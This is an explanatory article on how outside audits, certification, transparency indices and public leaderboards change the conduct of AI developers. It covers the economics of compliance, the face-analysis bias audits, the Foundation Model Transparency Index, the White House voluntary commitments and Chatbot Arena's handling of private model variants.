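# How third-party verification, attestation and certification change what AI developers do

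## What outside checks are and how a developer can respond to them

AI developers make claims about their systems, such as that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon or that hiring software treats men and women alike. Buyers and governments usually cannot verify these claims, because the developer holds the training data, the test results and often the model itself. In recent years, outsiders have begun to check. Some laws require independent audits, government institutes test models before release, and researchers publish scores without asking permission. Developers change what they do in response, but not always as the checkers hoped.

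### The kinds of check

Verification means checking a developer's claim about a system or a practice against evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It gives the example of a figure for training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. An outsider could compare the figure with the company's records of chip use. "Verification" is also a general name for every kind of check described below.

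An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't require a prior claim to check. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have run such tests on unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

In an audit, an outside party examines a system or an organisation against a stated standard and reports the result. New York City, for instance, requires a bias audit of some hiring software. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that the system or organisation meets the standard. AI software inside a medical device may need such a certificate before a company can sell the device in the European Union.

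An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made by a person or a piece of hardware. A chief executive who signs a statement that the company followed its own safety policy makes a human attestation. In hardware attestation, a chip issues a cryptographically signed record of its identity, configuration and operating state, so that a customer can check, for example, which software an AI server is running. Standards bodies use the word more narrowly. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines attestation as issuing a statement that requirements have been shown to be met. It calls the statement a declaration when the provider makes it and a certification when an independent body does.

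It also matters who does the checking. A first-party check is done by the developer, or, under the ISO/IEC definition, by a hired consultant whose work the developer controls. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Under these definitions some regulators are second parties because they represent users, but writers on AI policy generally count government testers as third parties. The definitions don't settle whether an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is independent. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the same question with pollution auditors.

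The EU's AI Act lets providers of certain high-risk systems assess themselves, while AI systems tied to already regulated products may go through third-party procedures (Burnat and Davidson, 2026, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*).

### When a precaution pays

Economists have a standard way of thinking about whether people obey a rule that somebody enforces. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The probability of conviction and the size of the punishment are separate levers in this theory. Applied to an AI developer, it says that the company takes a costly precaution when

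C < p × F + G

Here C is the cost of the precaution, p the probability that the verifier detects its absence, F the penalty, and G anything else the company gains by passing the check.

G can be large. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries, and to have evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. A developer can gain G even if it never pays for an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, which bear the costs when the AI system misbehaves. A safer system is worth more to these firms, so the provider recovers part of that value through the access fee. Because the provider receives only part of the value, it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The model covers only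 lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, so its results don't extend to catastrophes, whose victims mostly have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to public bodies, and a new law requires it to keep a trained team that reviews dangerous conversations. The team costs $4 million a year. If the team were missing, an inspector would have a 30% chance of noticing, and the fine is $10 million, so the expected fine is $3 million. On those numbers alone, the company saves money by ignoring the law. Now suppose that passing the inspection also brings government contracts worth $2 million in profit. The financial benefit of hiring the team rises to $5 million, which is more than the team costs.

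However, the company can pass more cheaply by spending $0.5 million to write a review policy, prepare training slides and compile a report on a few well-chosen conversations. An inspector who mostly reads documents would detect this only 5% of the time. For simplicity, this example assumes that the company keeps its contracts for the year even if the inspector catches it.

| Option (millions of dollars a year) | Cost | Expected fine | Contracts | Result |
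|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Hire the team | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Paperwork only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

Paperwork now leaves the developer $3 million better off than the real team would. Bigger contracts would not change this, because the developer earns them either way. The real team would become the better choice if the chance of seeing through the paperwork rose from 5% to more than 35%, or if the fine rose from $10 million to more than $70 million.

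Regulators often find it easier to raise fines than to inspect more often, because inspections cost money. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) note in *law, public enforcement of*, their survey of the theory. Becker showed that, for people who like taking risks, raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same percentage.

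How much an inspector sees depends on how the inspection is designed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an organisation with 20 safeguards, of which an auditor examines 8 and recognises a defect in an examined safeguard 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given defect is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. If the same auditor examined all 20 safeguards, the chance would be 80% in the first year.

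Wrongly clearing violators and wrongly condemning compliant companies both weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose an inspector makes the first mistake with probability a and the second with probability b. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, breaking the rule is then profitable if the gain exceeds p × (1 − a − b) × F. If a is 20% and b is 10%, the invented developer's expected fine for having no team falls from $3 million to an effective $2.1 million. False alarms matter because a company that might be fined anyway has less reason to comply. This is a practical worry for AI because a noisy safety test can produce both kinds of error.

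Lawmakers can also choose whether to punish a missing precaution or wait for the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an authority can fine the owner of a chemical tank for its substandard condition or for a spill. Fines for the missing precaution can be smaller, because most substandard tanks never leak, so this approach suits companies that could not pay for the full damage. But the authority must know which acts are dangerous and by how much, which is fairly clear for tanks and much less clear for language models.

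### Visible compliance, evidence and harm

The paperwork option depends on a company being able to spend separately on what the inspector sees and on what the company does. Burnat and Davidson build a fuller model on the same idea, in which a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, the organisation that uses it. The vendor chooses how auditable to make the system (t) and how much effort to put into reducing harm (e). The deployer then decides how closely to monitor it (m). Monitoring is worth less to a deployer that cannot easily change supplier, because evidence of a fault gives it little leverage.

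The model distinguishes visible compliance, verifiable evidence and actual harm reduction, which people often conflate. Visible compliance is the level of auditability t, which must reach a minimum t̄ before anyone will buy. Verifiable evidence is what an enforcer can act on, and it comes from the vendor's openness, the deployer's monitoring and independent audits, which contribute Δ. Actual harm reduction is e, which lowers the probability of harm from θ to θ − e.

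The vendor goes exactly to the floor and stops there, since any further openness costs money and exposes it to more penalties. Its effort against harm is

e* = (λF / k) × [H + Δ], where H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm) / (1 + βm)

up to the point where no harm remains. λF is the scale of the penalty and k measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. H is the exposure that comes from the vendor's own openness and the deployer's monitoring together, including an extra reward for the vendor, because a safer system attracts less monitoring. The constants α and β stand for how much usable evidence a unit of openness or of monitoring yields.

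Visible compliance enters this formula only through αt̄. If the required documents contain little that an enforcer could use, α is close to zero, and doubling the paperwork barely changes the vendor's effort, e. If the documents do provide useful evidence, a higher floor raises e, so the model is not an argument against documentation in general.

Effort can also fall while the paperwork stays the same. In a numerical example with a starting harm probability of 0.6, Burnat and Davidson hold the floor at 0.2 throughout. The final probability of harm is 0.37 with high switching costs and no independent audit, 0.27 with low switching costs, and zero with low switching costs plus a strong independent audit. A buyer comparing the vendor's documents would find the same level of auditability in all three settings. In this example, an audit contribution Δ of about 0.42 is enough to remove the harm,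 however locked in the deployer is.

Burnat and Davidson offer these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The result that vendors stop at the floor follows almost directly from the assumption that buyers care only whether a vendor meets it. If some buyers paid extra for a more auditable product, some vendors would go further. Δ stands for audits that produce real evidence. Burnat and Davidson warn that a captured or ceremonial audit adds almost nothing to Δ and can become one more piece of visible compliance.

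How much evidence an auditor can produce depends on their access to the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of behaviour can establish, compares the access needed to produce the evidence a rule accepts with the access independent verifiers actually have. Its scale runs from observing a model's behaviour, through partial access to its internals, to full access. When verifiers have less access than they need, they tend to fall back on behavioural tests. According to the paper, once regulators accept those tests as proof, later rules will probably copy the same standard.

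### The ways a developer can respond

Hiring the review team was a real improvement. The slides and the hand-picked report were symbolic compliance, which means doing what the verifier can see without reducing the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A developer can respond in at least five other ways, each of which affects a different part of the calculation.

In scope avoidance, a company changes or redescribes a system so that the rule no longer covers it. If the law covers chatbots that give advice, the company can describe its product as a search tool, or have a clerk approve each answer so that a human formally decides. The chance of detection and the penalty then both fall to zero for that product. Sometimes the change does lower the risk, as when the clerk reads the answers before approving them.

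Selective disclosure means running several tests and publishing only the favourable results. A system that would pass a noisy test 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The published results can all be accurate and still give a false overall picture. Auditor shopping is similarly selective. The developer picks the auditor it expects to be most lenient, which makes the system more likely to pass without changing it. To prevent auditor shopping, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

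A developer can also weaken its promise. Verification compares a company's conduct with its claims, so a company that promised to stop work on a dangerous model can instead promise to "consider appropriate measures". It will then pass the check more easily while doing less. Companies are most tempted to do this where the law holds them to standards they write themselves.

Finally, the company can leave the market. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may cause the model provider to exit. Whether exit reduces harm depends on where the customers go. Tsoy also discusses an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues in which a weak rule lowers safety investment. This effect disappears in Tsoy's model, which adds competition among the downstream firms and treats bargaining and safety costs differently. It is therefore unclear from these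 models whether weak rules are harmful or just ineffective.

### Why companies under the same check grow alike

The discussion so far has treated each developer as deciding alone, but in practice companies watch their regulators and each other, and they hire one another's staff. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) named three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field similar. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on. Stanford GSB's retrospective article, *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, gives the example of the New York television station WNET, which relied on government money and felt pressed to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share a training and carry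 their habits from one employer to the next.

All three could affect AI companies. A regulator that asks every developer for a risk report will receive similarly structured reports. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A company writing its first one has good reason to start from a competitor's, and a safety researcher it hires from that competitor will already know the template. The result is a conformity effect, a change that brings developers closer to what the verifier measures, whether or not it serves the underlying goal.

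Similarity by itself is therefore poor evidence that a check has worked. Companies that face the same technical problem often arrive at the same solution, so the similarity may not come from the check. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, notes that many empirical studies confused cause and effect by treating similarity as the reason practices spread, although in the theory it is a possible result.

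Organisations that look alike on paper may also work quite differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt formal structures such as offices, programmes and written procedures because society regards them as proper and rational. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. But the official procedure often gets in the way of efficient work, so the organisation keeps it in the manual, does its daily work differently, and lets inspection become too vague to reveal the gap. Sociologists call this decoupling.

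In Meyer and Rowan's account, unlike the paperwork example, nobody has to cheat. The people who write the policy may believe in it, and the inspector may be glad to find a policy. Becker's theory implies that the regulator should inspect more often. If Meyer and Rowan are right, more inspections of the same courteous kind would change little, because the inspection has become part of the ceremony. An inspector would instead have to look at the work itself, such as which conversations the review team read last month and what it did about them.

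### What counts as evidence of a change

A check changes a developer's conduct if the developer would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done in that case, so researchers have to estimate it.

The simplest way to measure an audit's effect is to compare the system before and after it. Suppose a hiring tool makes errors for 20% of applicants from one group, a critical audit is published, and a year later the figure is 8%. The audit may have caused the improvement, but AI systems change quickly for many reasons, and the vendor might have replaced the model anyway. Auditors also tend to choose conspicuously bad systems, and an unusually bad result is often followed by a better one through chance alone. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when a provider changes the model behind a service, the rule still applies but the audit evidence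 is about a model no longer in use. One remedy in the paper is to test the same property across a provider's successive models.

A comparison group helps separate an audit's effect from the general trend. If similar unaudited tools went from 20% to 12% over the same year, then 8 points of the audited tool's 12-point improvement would probably have happened anyway, leaving 4 for the audit. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the audit. Companies that volunteer for audits may already be planning to improve, which makes the audit look more effective than it is. Competitors who read about a damaging audit may also fix their own products, and the comparison then understates the audit's effect. Burnat and Davidson similarly warn about comparing sectors, since those with more audit access may also differ in their risks and institutional capacity.

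Random assignment deals with most of this. If a lottery decides which companies receive the stricter audit, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference too large to be chance must come from the audit. The result can still mislead if the worst companies drop out of the stricter group, because the group's average then improves although no company has changed. A result from one industry or country also may not carry over to another. Frontier developers are too few for a lottery among them to show much, though a regulator could hold one among smaller vendors or among the auditors.

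All three methods depend on what the researcher measures. If the researcher measures improvement with the verifier's own test, a company that has only learned to pass that test will count as improved, even in a perfectly randomised trial. Burnat and Davidson suggest tracking the gap between the performance vendors report and the performance outsiders measure independently. In their model, the gap narrows when a regulator or another third party gains real capacity to evaluate the systems.

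## Public scoring by researchers: face analysis, transparency and voluntary commitments

Researchers who publish scores cannot fine a company or keep its product off the market, so they rely on the damage a bad score could do to its reputation. Customers may move to a competitor with a better score, and lawmakers may start asking questions. Because there is no fine, F in the calculation above is zero, and a company takes the precaution only if it costs less than G, which here is mostly the business and goodwill the company would lose from a bad score.

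The size of G depends on who reads the score. A bank choosing between two suppliers has reason to ask about a bad score, because it will bear part of the damage if the software fails. Someone who uses a free chatbot may never hear about the score. What the researchers score also matters. They can test the product, as two researchers did with face-analysis software in 2017, or read what a company publishes about itself, as later projects have done with AI developers.

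### Face-analysis software

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (with its product Face++) sold software that guessed from a photo whether a person was a man or a woman. None gave accuracy figures on standard tests in its documentation. Such figures could have misled buyers anyway, because a product can score well on a collection of mostly lighter-skinned people while failing often on the few darker-skinned people in it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two existing photo collections and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin.

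*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Sweden, Finland and Iceland. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, and the gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. Across all the photos, the three products had error rates between 6.3% and 12.1%. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, compared with 50% for random guessing. For lighter-skinned men, no product had an error rate above 0.8%.

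Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African photos to check whether worse photos from the African parliaments could explain the pattern. These photos were as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types, and the pattern still held. All of Microsoft's errors on them were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018. The delay gave the companies time to react, much as security researchers warn a software maker before publishing a flaw. Because the paper covered three competitors, each company also knew that customers could compare it with the other two.

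In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photos, which nobody had shared with any company in the meantime. They also tested Amazon and the much smaller Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
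| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Megvii in 190. Within seven months, two of the three companies had nearly removed the difference, which showed that companies could fix the problem. Some people had suspected that darker skin was harder to photograph well enough for the software.

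The results are weaker evidence that the publicity caused the fix. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows how much those two had improved by 2018. If Amazon had been wrong on 50% of darker-skinned women in 2017, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft did. The table does show that Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed roughly as badly in August 2018 as the named companies had 15 months earlier.

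The researchers also did not choose the two extra companies at random. They added Amazon after news that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos was therefore under some pressure from that audit even though it wasn't named in it, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was. Other evidence suggests that the audit contributed to the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. But a general improvement in the software would also have helped that group more than lighter-skinned men, for whom it already made almost no errors.

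*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a third test, from October 2019, that gave better evidence. It compared Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photos of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited and had released a new version, while no earlier audit had covered Clarifai. On gender, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's gap on the parliamentary photos had been 31.4 points. Some of that drop may be because the celebrity photos were easier, but Clarifai's result shows that they were not easy for every system.

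The same test showed that the fix was narrow. The three products also estimated people's ages, which no public audit had examined. On that task, the gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, with the worst results for darker-skinned women in both cases. Clarifai's gap was 11.2 points. Age is harder to judge than gender, and Amazon's estimates fell within the permitted eight years only 58% of the time, which left more room for a gap. Still, whatever Microsoft and Amazon had done about gender had not carried over to age on the same faces. This is a fairly pure conformity effect. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits of this kind may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test.

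This narrowness mattered outside the laboratory because police use such software mainly to match faces and have little need for it to guess a person's gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms for matching and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some lawmakers had nevertheless proposed requiring audits like *Gender Shades* before approving face-recognition products.

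The repair also created a problem for people whose photos were used. Companies said they had improved their software largely by training it on more varied faces, and they needed a source for those faces. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photos on Flickr. The owners had licensed the photos for public use, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to the photos being used in a face-recognition dataset.

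In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, including in a letter from shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling to the police. The audit probably contributed to these decisions, but the timing suggests that the protests triggered them. The companies were no longer responding to an error rate, since Microsoft's had been close to zero since 2018.

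### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can measure the error rate of a face classifier, but they can learn how much electricity a company used to train a model, or whose writing it trained the model on, only if the company tells them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities began to score how much developers tell the public about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

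*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition of the index, which scores developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and what the developer does about misuse. For example, one indicator is whether the developer discloses the amount of compute used in the final training run. A developer gets the point if it discloses enough to satisfy the indicator's written definition, and zero otherwise.

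The developers take part in the scoring. The researchers ask each one for a report that answers all 100 indicators, and in 2025 they allowed four weeks. Two members of the team then score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The developer then sees its provisional score and has a week to reply, which often leads to a longer exchange of emails and meetings. During this stage in 2025, developers clarified or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. If a developer sends no report, the team searches public documents itself, which it did with some help from an AI agent in 2025.

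The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in May 2024, and the best score rose from 54 to 85. Part of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers used only what they could find, whereas in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which they then published. But developers also disclosed new information in these reports, on 16.6 indicators on average, and every developer that the researchers had scored in 2023 disclosed something new. Several revealed for the first time how much compute they had used. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

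Those disclosures are hard to attribute to anything else, since the developers made them in a report that the researchers had requested. This makes them better evidence than most before-and-after comparisons that a public score can get companies to publish more, but they do not show that companies would keep publishing.

In 2025 the average fell 17 points to 40.69, but the researchers had changed the test and the group of developers was different too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives the scores of the four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. These scores and those of the nine developers that appear in both years make it possible to split the fall into parts.

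| Group | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in the 2024 edition | 2024 | 58 |
| The 9 that returned in 2025 | 2024 | about 55 |
| The same 9 | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 developers in the 2025 edition | 2025 | 41 |

About two-thirds of the fall comes from the change in which developers were scored. The five that dropped out had scored above average, and the four newcomers averaged under 22. The remaining third, about 6 points, is the average fall among the nine that returned. Two of these improved. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in any edition, and Writer rose from 56 to 72. The other seven fell by about 14 points on average, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

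The 2025 test was harder, so those seven developers did not all become more secretive by that amount. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were altered versions of old ones. Under the old rules, for example, a developer earned a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development, so a developer that published the same text in both years could lose the point. The researchers relaxed a few requirements, for instance by asking for only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

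Wan and colleagues looked for real decline by comparing what the same developer disclosed on the same subject in 2024 and 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Meta described in a technical report which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but published no such report for Llama 4. Mistral's case is different because the company changed its flagship from a model anyone could download to one it did not release for download. These examples establish that some decline was real, but not how much of the 6 points it explains.

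The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy. Refusing to submit a report lowers a company's score but has few other consequences. Developers that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose information the researchers had to find themselves. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of its 37-point fall may reflect the missing report.

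Wan and colleagues tried to separate developers' reluctance to fill in a form from their reluctance to disclose. They looked at six indicators that depend on publicly available material, such as a change log or downloadable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers that submitted reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and those that didn't averaged 3.5. The developers that didn't submit reports were therefore less open, but the difference was much smaller than in the full scores.

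The largest American developers ranked near the middle, between fourth and ninth place out of 13. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues considered whether the forum coordinates what its members disclose and knew of no evidence that it does. Their explanation is that big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. In the terms used above, G rises steeply at the bottom of the table and then flattens out. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts the same behaviour when buyers care only about a minimum, but here the developers are trying to avoid the embarrassment of coming last.

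The explanation is plausible, but the researchers infer it from the scores alone, and it fits some of the five developers better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI had matching results on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. Meta's rank may be due more to its own retreat from transparency than to a shared incentive, since it ranked first in 2023 among the developers scored repeatedly. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives more weight to such differences and concludes that a developer's score depends mainly on how much the company chooses to care about transparency.

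Who buys the product also seems to matter. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers take on some of a model's risk when they build it into their own products, so they have reason to ask what is in it. IBM advertises its models on this basis. But three companies are a small sample, and Amazon, which also sells to businesses, scored 39.

IBM's report also shows how scorers can shape the reports they score. In 2025 the researchers gave developers an example of a good answer for each indicator, and nearly every IBM answer followed that format. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how organisations conform to outside expectations. It isn't necessarily bad, because IBM filled the template with real information. For example, it put the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a figure almost no other developer disclosed for its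 own model.

No 2026 edition has appeared yet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, still describes the 2025 decline as the current state of transparency. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers wrote several of their 2025 indicators to match the official template. If scores on those indicators jump in the next edition, the law will be the more likely cause.

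### The White House commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the White House announced in 2023. One was to protect their model weights, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The government set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed criteria for the eight commitments and scored 16 companies on what they had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

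The zeros mean that the researchers found nothing relevant in public, not that the 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps because its security staff don't want to reveal their defences to potential thieves. It would score lower than a company that publishes an excellent policy nobody there follows, because the score is based on public statements.

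Suppose 12 of the 16 companies protect their weights well, but only four of them describe how. The disclosure score is then 25%, although 75% of the companies keep the promise. If four more publish a description the following year, the score doubles to 50% without any company changing its security.

Wan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 developers in the 2025 index disclosed how they prevent theft of their weights, and they credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so their numbers can't reliably show a change over time. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both studies, so people who built the index are also judging its influence. Even if the index did lead companies to say more about security, nobody outside the companies knows whether it made the weights any safer.

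The transparency index has the same limit, but it matters less there because the index is meant to measure disclosure. A developer even earns a point for saying it doesn't know its energy use and naming the supplier that does. For the White House commitments, disclosure is only a proxy for what the public wanted, which was for the companies to test and secure their models. A published account matters mainly because someone could then verify it. For example, an auditor can compare a written description of who may access the weights with the access records. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose, in a form outsiders can verify, how they meet their commitments. They also criticise commitments that are too vague to score properly.

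A company can avoid a bad score by wording its commitments vaguely or by weakening them. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on the latest AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades the leading developers. No company got better than a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Grades may still have some effect, because the companies might have weakened their commitments further without them, but all four evidently decided that the bad publicity was acceptable.

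### When public naming works

Of all these efforts, the face-analysis audits came closest to changing the products themselves. One advantage they had over most of the later projects was that anyone could see the problem in their results. IBM's software, for example, misjudged 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A transparency score of 35 is harder to interpret because it adds up 100 separate decisions, and a company can raise it by disclosing whatever is easiest to disclose. Google and Amazon finished two points apart in 2025 although they differed on 18 indicators.

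It also helped that the auditors named several competitors together. Some earlier tests of commercial products had kept the companies anonymous, so customers could not act on the results. Others had named a single company, which could point out that nobody knew whether its rivals were better. The strongest example is Amazon, which was far behind in August 2018, before any audit had named it for this fault, and had almost no gap on gender by October 2019.

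Fixing the face analysis software also carried less risk for developers than disclosing training data does. More varied training photos solved most of the problem within months and made the software more accurate overall, so Microsoft and Megvii gave up nothing they wanted to keep. Authors and publishers are suing AI developers over training data, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A few extra points on an index are not worth that legal risk, which may be why developers averaged only 15% on the properties of their training data. Anthropic told the researchers that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary.

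After IBM updated its software, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test. Raji and Buolamwini tested the updated software again and found a rate of 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was more than 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Without this second audit, the public would have had only IBM's figure.

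A repeat test has to stay the same for its results to be comparable, but a company that knows the test can prepare for it. The transparency researchers rewrote most of their indicators in 2025 and lost much of the comparison with 2024. Raji and Buolamwini kept the old photos. They had not released them, but *Gender Shades* described the collection well enough for a determined company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. The celebrity photos of 2019 were a reasonable answer to this problem, because they let the researchers ask the same question about new faces. The researchers also added a question about age, which showed them what the companies had not changed.

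## A public leaderboard and the selection of favourable results

The companies in the face-analysis audits could not choose which of their results the researchers published. On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, now Arena), the best-known public ranking of language models, a developer could enter many versions of a model privately and then put only one on the public list.

Developers face no fine for a bad leaderboard result either, but a good one can be very valuable. Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now use these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

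### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site had collected over 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described its method, and about 3 million by the spring of 2025.

The share of votes a model wins would be a poor score, because it depends on the opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports. It gives each model a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

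P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, and one rated 10 points above should win 51.4% of the time. The software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can still compare two models that were never paired if they had the same opponents.

Every rating contains some luck, since it depends on which visitors came and what they asked. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of this error is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, which is enough to matter when the leaders are close together. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work by researchers at MIT and IBM, who changed which model ranked first in one Arena dataset by removing 2 of its 57,477 votes. They had searched for the most influential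 votes, so removing two at random would rarely do this.

### Private variants and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena's public data leave out private entries. To find them, the team collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the ranking. The answers pointed to 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. This method can fail because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were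 ChatGPT.

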